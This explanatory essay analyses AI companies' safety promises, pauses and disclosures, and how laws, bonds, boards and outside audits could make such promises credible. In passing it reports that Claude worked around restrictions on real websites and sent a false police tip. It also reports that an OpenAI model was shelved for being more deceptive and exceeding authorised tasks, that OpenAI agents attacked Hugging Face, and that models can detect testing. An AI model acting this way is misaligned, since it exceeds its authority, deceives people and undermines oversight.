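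Williams and Freund reach a different verdict from Mowshowitz, but all three prefer an open change to a quiet breach and say the change reduced trust in Anthropic. The two analyses differ mainly in how much the people they describe had believed the promise. Williams and Freund write that they already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, so they lost little when Anthropic dropped the promise. The people Mowshowitz describes had arranged part of their lives around it. The false-signal account of hypocrisy predicts this difference.

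"Candid correction" is a good description of what Anthropic said about the future, but a less accurate one of what it said about the past. In its February announcement, Anthropic explained why the old rules did not work, but not why employees had described them as binding when the text contained a way out. Williams and Freund also fault the company for not correcting that impression, and in the experiments on honest hypocrites, only correcting the false impression helped.

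People will match the revision to different sequences among the four set out earlier, depending on which promise they have in mind. Someone who heard "we will pause if our safeguards fall behind, whatever others do" will see a promise followed by a breach, the most damaging of the four. Someone who read the policy closely will see a company that changed its position before acting, which the research on politicians suggests is still damaging. The new policy also resembles the flexible stance of the candidate who thought lying was sometimes okay, so it may lower people's expectations even if Anthropic behaves well afterward.

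The change cost Anthropic no revenue and removed the risk of a very expensive pause, but it damaged the company's credibility by an amount that is hard to measure. Outsiders could see exactly what had changed by comparing Anthropic's 2025 text with the new one, but they will never know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise if its safeguards had fallen behind.

The revision made Anthropic's promises about its own conduct harder to rely on, but it did not weaken the company's claims about the dangers of AI. Anthropic's argument against stopping development alone assumes that careless developers could cause a catastrophe, and the company has committed to saying when its own models pose significant risks.

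### From a summer pause to a call for a slowdown

Six months later, Anthropic did pause some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. The incidents that led to these changes involved models that Anthropic had deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards in a test.

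In this case Anthropic corrected its conduct after the fact, which audiences tend to forgive until the offence is repeated. The correction took engineers away from building products to fix security. But outsiders knew about the moves and the criteria only because Anthropic described them in a blog post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

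Later that month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that in recent months he had become convinced that AI companies needed to be more prudent and should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

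The essay follows the pattern of releasing first and warning afterwards, but it explicitly states a change of mind. The change is more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic, which had said in February that it could not promise to slow down alone. However, most of the plan called for action by others. Karpf pointed out that the call came from the company winning the race, with two profitable quarters behind it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run its competitors, responded favourably, which suggests that they did not think they would have to give up much by agreeing either.

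Amodei made one promise that depended on nobody else, which was to let in the outside evaluators. By November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had begun working with them. A kept promise like this gets less attention because there is nothing to accuse anyone of.

### The October disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

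Fortune reported in July that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed that its controls had not worked as intended and that it had taken weeks to notice. The admission was embarrassing and gave regulators and competitors material to use against it, and a company that only wanted to look safe would have preferred silence. The disclosure is therefore a reason to trust Anthropic's account of its failures more, and to be less sure that its safeguards are working at any given moment.

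Outsiders could check some of this. The Philadelphia police could look for the tip in their own records, but they could not find out how many other incidents there had been, or whether Anthropic had disclosed all those it knew about. Suspending internet access had some drawback, since researchers learn less about how a model behaves online when their tests cut it off from the internet, but the suspension also happened inside the company.

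### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

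The delay was one of several measures. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one.

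Within nine months of dropping its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, Anthropic delayed training because it wanted better safeguards. The old policy might not have required the delay, and the new one apparently did not, since Amodei described it as a proactive attempt to meet a higher standard. The delay fits none of the four sequences, because it brought the company's conduct closer to its warnings. Supporters can say that Anthropic acts responsibly without a binding promise, though critics can answer that the company chose how long the delay would last and the conditions for ending it.

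Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is plausible in commercial terms. But Lifland's estimate of its effect on safety, based on the AI Futures Project's model, is that it will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters think this figure is slightly too low.

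Forecasters estimated that if a company postponed one training run by six weeks while the rest of its research and development continued, the development people are worried about would be delayed by at most about four days. The effect is small because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods and use those improvements when the run starts. The estimate comes from a model of how AI will speed up AI research, and such models are very uncertain. But a delay would have to be many times more effective than this to give safety researchers much more time.

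The 14-day wait got less attention but may matter more, because it applies to every new generation of models and its effects build up, unlike those of a single postponed training run. The forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept to the wait as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei called the wait an experiment, though, and suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone.

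Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning, and investors may have thought that a more secure company was worth more in the long run. Whatever the reason, a delay is a weaker signal of commitment to safety if it raises the share price than if it lowers it.

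In the earlier worked example, a delay raised the listener's belief in the company's sincerity from 0.6 to 0.86, because she thought a strategic company would delay with a probability of only 0.1. If she now thinks that investors reward delays, she might raise that probability to 0.3. The delay then takes her from 0.6 to only 0.67:

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67.

Moving staff may be a stronger signal than delaying a training run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, argued that people should also consider Anthropic's other sacrifices, such as taking researchers off capabilities work. When a company in a close race moves more than 100 people away from building models, it loses months of their work that it cannot recover, whereas a delayed training run can still benefit from what the company learns in the meantime.

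Outsiders could verify very little of this at the time. They could not see a training run that had not started, or tell whether the company would have been ready to start it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan noted rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts dismissed. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's statement may still be accurate, since a discovery is not an incident, but for those few days outsiders had no good way to judge what Anthropic knew when it decided to wait.

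The delay did not win over all the company's critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks and a rising share price probably don't meet that test. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

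### OpenAI shelves one model and releases another

OpenAI's main act of restraint that autumn was to shelve a model it had already built. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

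OpenAI seems to have kept its promise here. The *Preparedness Framework* would lead people to expect OpenAI to hold back a model that fails safety tests, whether or not the framework's rule on High models applied in this case. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics had accused OpenAI of failing to behave in this sort of way.

Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI more visibly than delaying pretraining hurt Anthropic. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and had planned to sell it within weeks. It also had to tell customers and competitors that its newest model was less trustworthy than it should have been. A purely strategic company would be reluctant to say that, but it might still hold back a model that behaved badly enough to annoy customers. A coding agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision doesn't show how OpenAI would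 treat a dangerous model that sold well.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If it met the same customer needs as GPT-6.1 would have, the company lost only a month or two of sales. OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The lack of an October launch could be a result of those requirements or of an ordinary delay in fixing a faulty product.

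To someone who knows only that OpenAI warns about AI, the November launch is one more case of the company giving warnings and then releasing a model. Someone who knows that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 in September has a better reason to be reassured, because the company had recently shown that it would hold back a model that failed its tests. How much better depends on why GPT-6.2 passed. If it did well on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, the company's safety process worked as it should. If OpenAI had instead changed the tests or lowered the pass mark, the public would still have seen one model withdrawn in September and a new one on sale in November.

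## Regaining trust and making promises costly to break

Anthropic has dropped a promise that some of its supporters relied on, and critics accuse OpenAI of breaking several of its own. A company can respond by apologising, denying the charge or making a new promise, but experiments suggest that these statements do little to restore trust once people think the company deceived them. It can also arrange to lose something if it breaks a promise, which gives people a reason to believe the promise even if they don't trust the company.

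### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 business students to act as managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a recruiter tell an applicant that people at her last firm had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, the accusers said she either didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or did it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

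The apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was about competence. When it was about integrity, students thought the applicant was more honest if she denied it, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility.

The researchers attribute this to people weighing evidence about competence and integrity differently. A skilled accountant can make a mistake, so one mistake is weak evidence about her skill. But people assume that an honest accountant would never commit fraud, so a single fraud seems to prove she is dishonest. Good behaviour afterwards does little to change that view, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them or when someone is watching. An apology confirms the offence but also offers hope of improvement. Listeners give more weight to the hope after a failure of competence, and to the confession after a failure of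 integrity.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The pattern held, and a guilty applicant generally lost more trust if she had denied the charge. But if she was guilty of deliberate fraud, falsely denying it barely lowered her ratings on most measures, including perceived integrity. People who have cheated therefore have a reason to deny it even if the truth may come out.

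These experiments suggest that the best way to restore a company's image depends on what people think went wrong, though Fuoli notes that specialists in crisis communication have generally considered an apology best. When Anthropic admitted in October that its controls had failed to keep Claude off real websites, it was describing a failure of competence, so candour was probably its best response. People who think Anthropic knowingly let its staff oversell the promise to pause see a failure of integrity, and may treat an apology as a confession. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework, OpenAI denied it and said the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can learn little from that denial, because a guilty company that understood these results would respond the same way as an innocent one.

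### Promising to do better

A promise can restore trust faster than an apology, but a previous lie removes most of that advantage. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 participants played seven rounds of a game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

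Half the participants also received false messages before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

Among participants whose partner had not lied, the promise raised the probability of passing the money in the third round by 58 percentage points. The apology raised it by only 6 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. After a lie, the promise raised it by only about 7 points.

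By the end, every participant had seen the same five rounds of fair behaviour. They then rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. The figures are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more trust.

| Message before round three | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Apology | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise | 4.77 | 2.65 |
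| Apology and promise | 4.85 | 2.64 |

Good behaviour alone eventually persuaded people to pass the money about as often as good behaviour with a promise, but only when the partner had not lied. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that without any later message, a lie would leave participants 37 percentage points less likely to pass the money even in the long run. The apology they tested did not mention the lie, explain it or offer compensation, so a better one might have helped.

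The participants resemble people who believed Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. If those people now feel deceived, a new promise from Anthropic will probably do little to restore their trust, and a record of kept promises may restore only some of it.

The game also made trust easier to regain than it would be in real life, because participants who refused to pass the money still learned how much the partner would have returned. Someone who stops trusting an AI company usually can't see whether it has started running the tests it used to skip.

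### Offering more than words

A company can also try to make amends by giving something up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Matching Between the Adopted Corporate Response Strategy and the Type*, asked 420 people, most of them students, about an invented company that failed to live up to its principles. In some versions the company deceived people on purpose, for example by claiming to put food safety first while using cheap waste oil in its products. In others it fell short without meaning to, for example by giving poor areas only 500,000 of a promised 10 million yuan because the departments that received the money were corrupt.

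The company also either pledged money to health or environmental causes two months before or after the news came out, or made no such pledge. The figures measure, on a scale from 1 to 7, how willing participants were to criticise the company, complain about it or support a boycott.

| What the company did | Pledge before the news | Pledge after the news | No pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived people on purpose | 4.30 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
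| Fell short without meaning to | 2.92 | 3.55 | 3.50 |

The late pledge reduced hostility only towards the company that had deliberately deceived, perhaps because people saw it as an attempt to put things right. The company that had meant well gained some goodwill from the early pledge, but the late one may have looked like a reaction to bad publicity. BP's experience fits this pattern, since its green advertising helped while drivers could still think the oil spill was bad luck.

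The result seems to conflict with the advice to deny a failure of integrity, but the researchers tested a promise to spend money, not an apology or a denial. Such a promise may be more convincing than an expression of regret. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) found that accepting a loss (penance) and accepting controls on future behaviour (regulation) both repaired trust when they made the offender seem truly sorry. An AI company that has broken a promise to test its models could therefore pay for outside research on testing, or accept a penalty if it skips a test again.

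### The arithmetic of a promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a company would gain $300 million in extra sales by skipping a promised safety test, but would lose $500 million in fines, damages and lost business if someone proved it did.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the company does |
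|---|---|---|
| 30% | $150 million | Skips the test |
| 60% | $300 million | Has no financial reason to prefer either |
| 70% | $350 million | Runs the test |

By the same formula, if the chance of detection is 30 percent, the penalty for breaking a promise must exceed $300 million divided by 0.3, or $1 billion.

A listener who knows these quantities can expect the company to run the test even if she doubts its executives are sincere. In practice she can only estimate the quantities, and the company has an interest in making the penalty sound large.

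The formula also treats the company as one person who weighs all the consequences. A fine that shareholders pay in five years may not deter an executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so no fine could match the harm of the worst accidents these companies describe. But managers who care about safety, or about their own reputations, will keep some promises that the formula predicts they would break.

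Outside inspectors can raise the chance of detection. Laws, bonds, governing bodies and pacts with rivals mostly change the penalty or the gain.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 makes some of a large AI developer's voluntary promises legally binding by requiring it to follow the safety framework it publishes. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say about them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that New York (through the RAISE Act) and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act.

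| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025, and power to fine in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

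In the worked example, California's fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. The state would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel a gain of $300 million. The highest European fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter it if the chance of detection exceeded 20 percent. That assumes the European Commission would impose the maximum, which it may be reluctant to do for one missed test.

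A company that breaks a state law may also lose customers or face lawsuits in which the violation serves as evidence. These costs could be much larger than the fine but are harder to predict.

Under SB 53, a company can loosen its own obligations by rewriting its safety framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore still abandon a promise, but not secretly. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect fines under the law, so a watchdog like the Midas Project can complain about a violation but can't enforce the law.

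Legislators can weaken these laws too. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Congress could also override the state laws.

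A company can leave its most demanding promises out of the document it is legally required to follow. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy may not violate the duty to follow the framework, though a misleading statement about that promise could still cause legal trouble.

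The law can also fail to cover the event people most want it to cover. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents. The law counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that leaving out such an attack was a mistake.

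There is little evidence yet about how much these laws change companies' behaviour. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine these companies for only four months.

### Laws against deception

A company can be liable for a false safety claim even if no AI law requires it to say anything. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. "We test every model before release" could be such a statement. State attorneys general have similar powers.

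In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

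Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". California's Attorney General filed the complaint about the Hugging Face attack in November. The complaint disputes OpenAI's alleged assurance that it kept its tests under strict control.

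Deception law has one clear advantage over SB 53: a company can rewrite its safety framework before breaking it, but it can't change what it has already told customers. An agency can still drop a case or settle it cheaply, but no agency can waive the claims of all the others.

The penalty for a company's first broken promise may be small, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company the first time it makes a deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the practice, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order on privacy.

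Vague claims are also hard to prove false. Courts have not yet decided the cases against OpenAI, so it is unclear which of its statements, if any, were specific enough to count as deception.

These cases may also discourage honest warnings. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's alleged knowledge of the danger against the company, and a company's published warnings are good evidence of what it knew. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish fewer warnings. A state could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to lower the penalty.

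### Forfeitable bonds

A company can set its own penalty, without waiting for a regulator, by depositing money that it will lose if it breaks its word. Economists call this posting a hostage. Raub (2004) identifies three ways such a deposit can build trust: it gives the company a reason to keep its promise, it can compensate the people the company lets down, and it signals that the company expects to keep its word.

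In the worked example, the company would lose $500 million if someone caught it skipping the test, but with a 30 percent chance of detection, it needs to stand to lose more than $1 billion. A bond of just over $500 million would make up the difference. A careful company would expect to get the bond back, while one that planned to skip the test would have a 30 percent chance of losing it.

The best evidence about bonds comes from *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005). In the first experiment, participants read a real newspaper article about an incident caused by a well-known maker of musical instruments. Some then read that the company had volunteered to accept monitoring and a penalty for any future dishonesty, while others read that it had agreed to this after its stakeholders demanded it.

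Participants trusted the company more when it had volunteered for the arrangement, but an imposed arrangement did not improve their opinion of the company. A second, similar study found the same result, and a third found that a voluntary arrangement also affected how people acted when their own interests were at stake. The penalty was the same whether the arrangement was voluntary or imposed, so the difference must have come from what participants inferred about the company from its volunteering.

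An AI company could place a bond with an independent trustee, who would decide when the company forfeits it. The bond would prove little if the company could withdraw it or choose the judge. The trustee would also need a clear test for a breach, because a company with $500 million at stake would dispute any ambiguous wording. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be too vague, so the condition should be something specific, such as publishing test results before launch. Large bonds would favour rich companies, since an equally careful start-up might not be able to afford one.

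### When a penalty changes conduct but not trust

Companies don't volunteer for legal penalties, so the experiments on volunteering suggest that laws may make companies behave better without making people trust them more. Nakayachi and Watabe give a real example from Japan, where the government greatly tightened its checks on beef after a case of mad cow disease. A company that shipped infected meat would have been ruined, but the public still avoided beef for a long time.

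Contracts can have a similar effect. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes research from 2002 in which binding contracts seemed to keep people from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. If a partner has to cooperate, people can learn little about his character from it. Sitkin and Roth's *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust* argues that formal rules address doubts about whether someone will do a task reliably, but not doubts about whether he shares one's values.

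Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Robbins (2016) argues that outside constraints do increase trust when people attribute good behavior to the situation rather than to character. A strict law should therefore reassure someone who thinks AI companies will be careful only if the law makes them, while someone who already thinks Anthropic is careful by nature would learn less from it.

Reliability may be enough to make safety claims believable. An airline passenger doesn't need to know whether the chief executive cares about her, as long as the law makes skipping maintenance too expensive. Likewise, a user who doesn't trust an AI company in general can still believe that it tested its model. But no law can list every future danger, so people still have to rely on a company's values when something happens that the rules don't cover.

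### Bodies that can overrule management

A company can also give someone else the power to stop it. Nakayachi and Watabe cite a 1993 study by Paul Slovic, who asked people how various events would affect their trust in a nuclear power plant. The only one that substantially increased it was creating an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Participants judged a description, so the study doesn't show how such a board would behave or whether people would keep trusting it.

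AI companies have given some of this power to bodies within their own structure rather than to their critics. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint directors to its board. According to Williams and Freund, the trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger other companies already create. This requirement matters because a company under pressure could use that argument to justify almost any release.

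The trust's authority has limits. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its members' consent. The members also depend on Anthropic's staff for much of what they know about the company's models.

OpenAI's board showed in November 2023 that formal power may not be enough. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had no duty to maximise profit. It dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back as chief executive within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

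The board had not said it was stopping a dangerous model, so the episode is not a direct test of a safety veto. But it shows that employees and investors can pressure a board into reversing a decision. A board would be in a stronger position if it used a narrow power for a reason announced in advance, such as a failed test, than if it dismissed a popular leader without much explanation. Directors who can show staff the failed test also have a better chance of keeping the staff's support.

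When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee would keep the authority to halt releases. This agreement would make it harder for management to abolish the committee quietly. The committee could still fail by never using its authority, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had found no serious problems or hadn't looked for them.

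### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears falling behind its rivals can promise to hold back as long as they do the same, which can reduce the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose the $300 million in the worked example comes from selling a new kind of model for six months while rivals wait, at $50 million a month. If the rivals' promises lapse as soon as the company launches, and they can launch their own models two months later, the company gains only $100 million. The expected penalty at a 30 percent chance of detection is $150 million, so the company can no longer expect to profit from breaking its promise.

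If one reckless company breaks such a promise, it could release all the others from theirs, including those that would have preferred to wait. Companies can also disagree about whether a rival has broken its promise, and each has a financial reason to conclude that the rival has. Anthropic's appendix on competitors has this weakness, since the company judges for itself whether its conditions for delay hold.

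A conditional promise can raise standards by letting one careful company improve the conduct of another. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match any competitor whose protections are clearly more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. But "significant effort" and "similar cost" leave Anthropic plenty of room to refuse.

Rivals who want a firmer agreement may run into competition law, which restricts deals between companies to limit what they sell. Governments could exempt safety agreements or impose the limits themselves. A company is also more likely to wait for its rivals if an outside party can confirm that they are waiting.

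### The cost of being bound

A binding promise can force a company to do the wrong thing when circumstances change. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy referred to a future "ASL-4" safety standard that the company never clearly defined. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, says the highest security standards aren't currently possible. A company bound to meet an impossible standard would have to stop indefinitely, even if a more modest precaution would be enough.

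The trade-off depends on how much outsiders trust the company's judgement. As an invented example, suppose a rule requires a pause in ten future cases. In six, the danger is real and each pause saves the public $1 billion. The other four are false alarms, and each pause costs the public $500 million.

| Who decides | When development pauses | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| A strict rule | All ten cases | $4 billion |
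| A careful company | The six dangerous cases | $6 billion |
| A company swayed by profit | Three of the dangerous cases | $3 billion |

An outsider who knew that the company was careful would let it decide. If she thinks the probability that it is careful is p, she should expect discretion to be worth 6p + 3(1 − p) billion dollars, which exceeds the $4 billion from a rigid rule only when p is more than one third. So people who distrust AI companies can reasonably ask for rigid rules even if they know the rules will sometimes be wrong.

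An independent body with power to waive the rule could do better than the rule alone. If it lifted the pause in three of the four false alarms, and never in a dangerous case, the benefit would rise to $5.5 billion. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company itself could revise the rules or use the escape clause, so outsiders still had to trust its judgement.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with AI agents that make commitments to one another. Agents that can't commit may miss chances to cooperate, but the paper lists "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the dangers for agents that can.

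A company can reduce the risk of a mistake by promising to follow a procedure or spend a certain amount, rather than to achieve a particular result. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would still make sense if the science changed, and outsiders could check them fairly easily. But they would guarantee less, because a well-staffed safety team can fail and a board can approve a dangerous model.

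### How penalties can teach companies to promise less

The formula for keeping a promise applies only once a company has made one, and a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. Some firms have already hidden their sustainability certifications to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. Fines or forfeited bonds would give companies another reason to keep quiet.

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, which can discourage companies from promising more. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises three and runs all three. Only the first has broken the law, even though it ran more tests. Lawyers at both companies would have reason to recommend promising fewer tests next year.

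One company's retreat from its promises can also lead others to retreat. Williams and Freund fear Anthropic's will, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. If customers and regulators judge each company only against its own promises, the company that promised least will look the most reliable.

Customers could counteract this by rewarding stronger promises. If banks or government departments refused to buy from companies that don't commit to particular tests, a company could lose sales for having a weak framework as well as for breaking one. Governments could also set minimum commitments that no company can remove from its framework. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have proposed a bill that would go further by setting "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen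 AI guardrails* (2026).

How well a legal minimum works depends on how well the government knows what to require. GovAI calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 was meant to gather the evidence first by making companies disclose what they do about the risks. Regulators who rely on those disclosures need a way to check whether they are true.

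## Letting outsiders check

A company's statement that it ran every safety test gives people little reason to believe it unless someone who doesn't share the company's interests can check the records and contradict it. Such checks also make skipped tests more likely to be discovered, which gives the company more reason to run every test as promised.

### Claims that someone else can refute

Miles Brundage and colleagues set out this idea for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They called a claim verifiable if it is precise enough for evidence and argument to count for or against it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, but "Outside testers had two weeks with this model before launch" qualifies because the testers can confirm or deny it.

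Brundage and colleagues recommended several ways to produce the evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws (bug bounties), shared records of accidents, and logs that an auditor can follow. Companies were slow to adopt some of these. At the end of 2024, half of the companies in the study of the White House commitments had no public evidence of a bug bounty for their AI.

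Outside testing spread faster among the leading companies, but testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model can do damage while only the company is using it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, which testing the model doesn't reveal. And models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

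In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By the autumn, evaluators were working inside Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices.

How much a check should change someone's mind depends on the checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a 50 percent chance that a company ran a promised test. The company's own statement doesn't move her. An independent checker would confirm the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so a confirmation raises her belief to

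(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A checker who depends on the company might confirm a false claim with probability 0.8. The same confirmation would then raise her belief to only about 0.53, so she would learn almost nothing from the outside check.

### How Gujarat changed its pollution auditors

The best evidence on what makes a checker honest comes from industrial pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution.

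The system had strict rules on paper. An auditing firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the required readings cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

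The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
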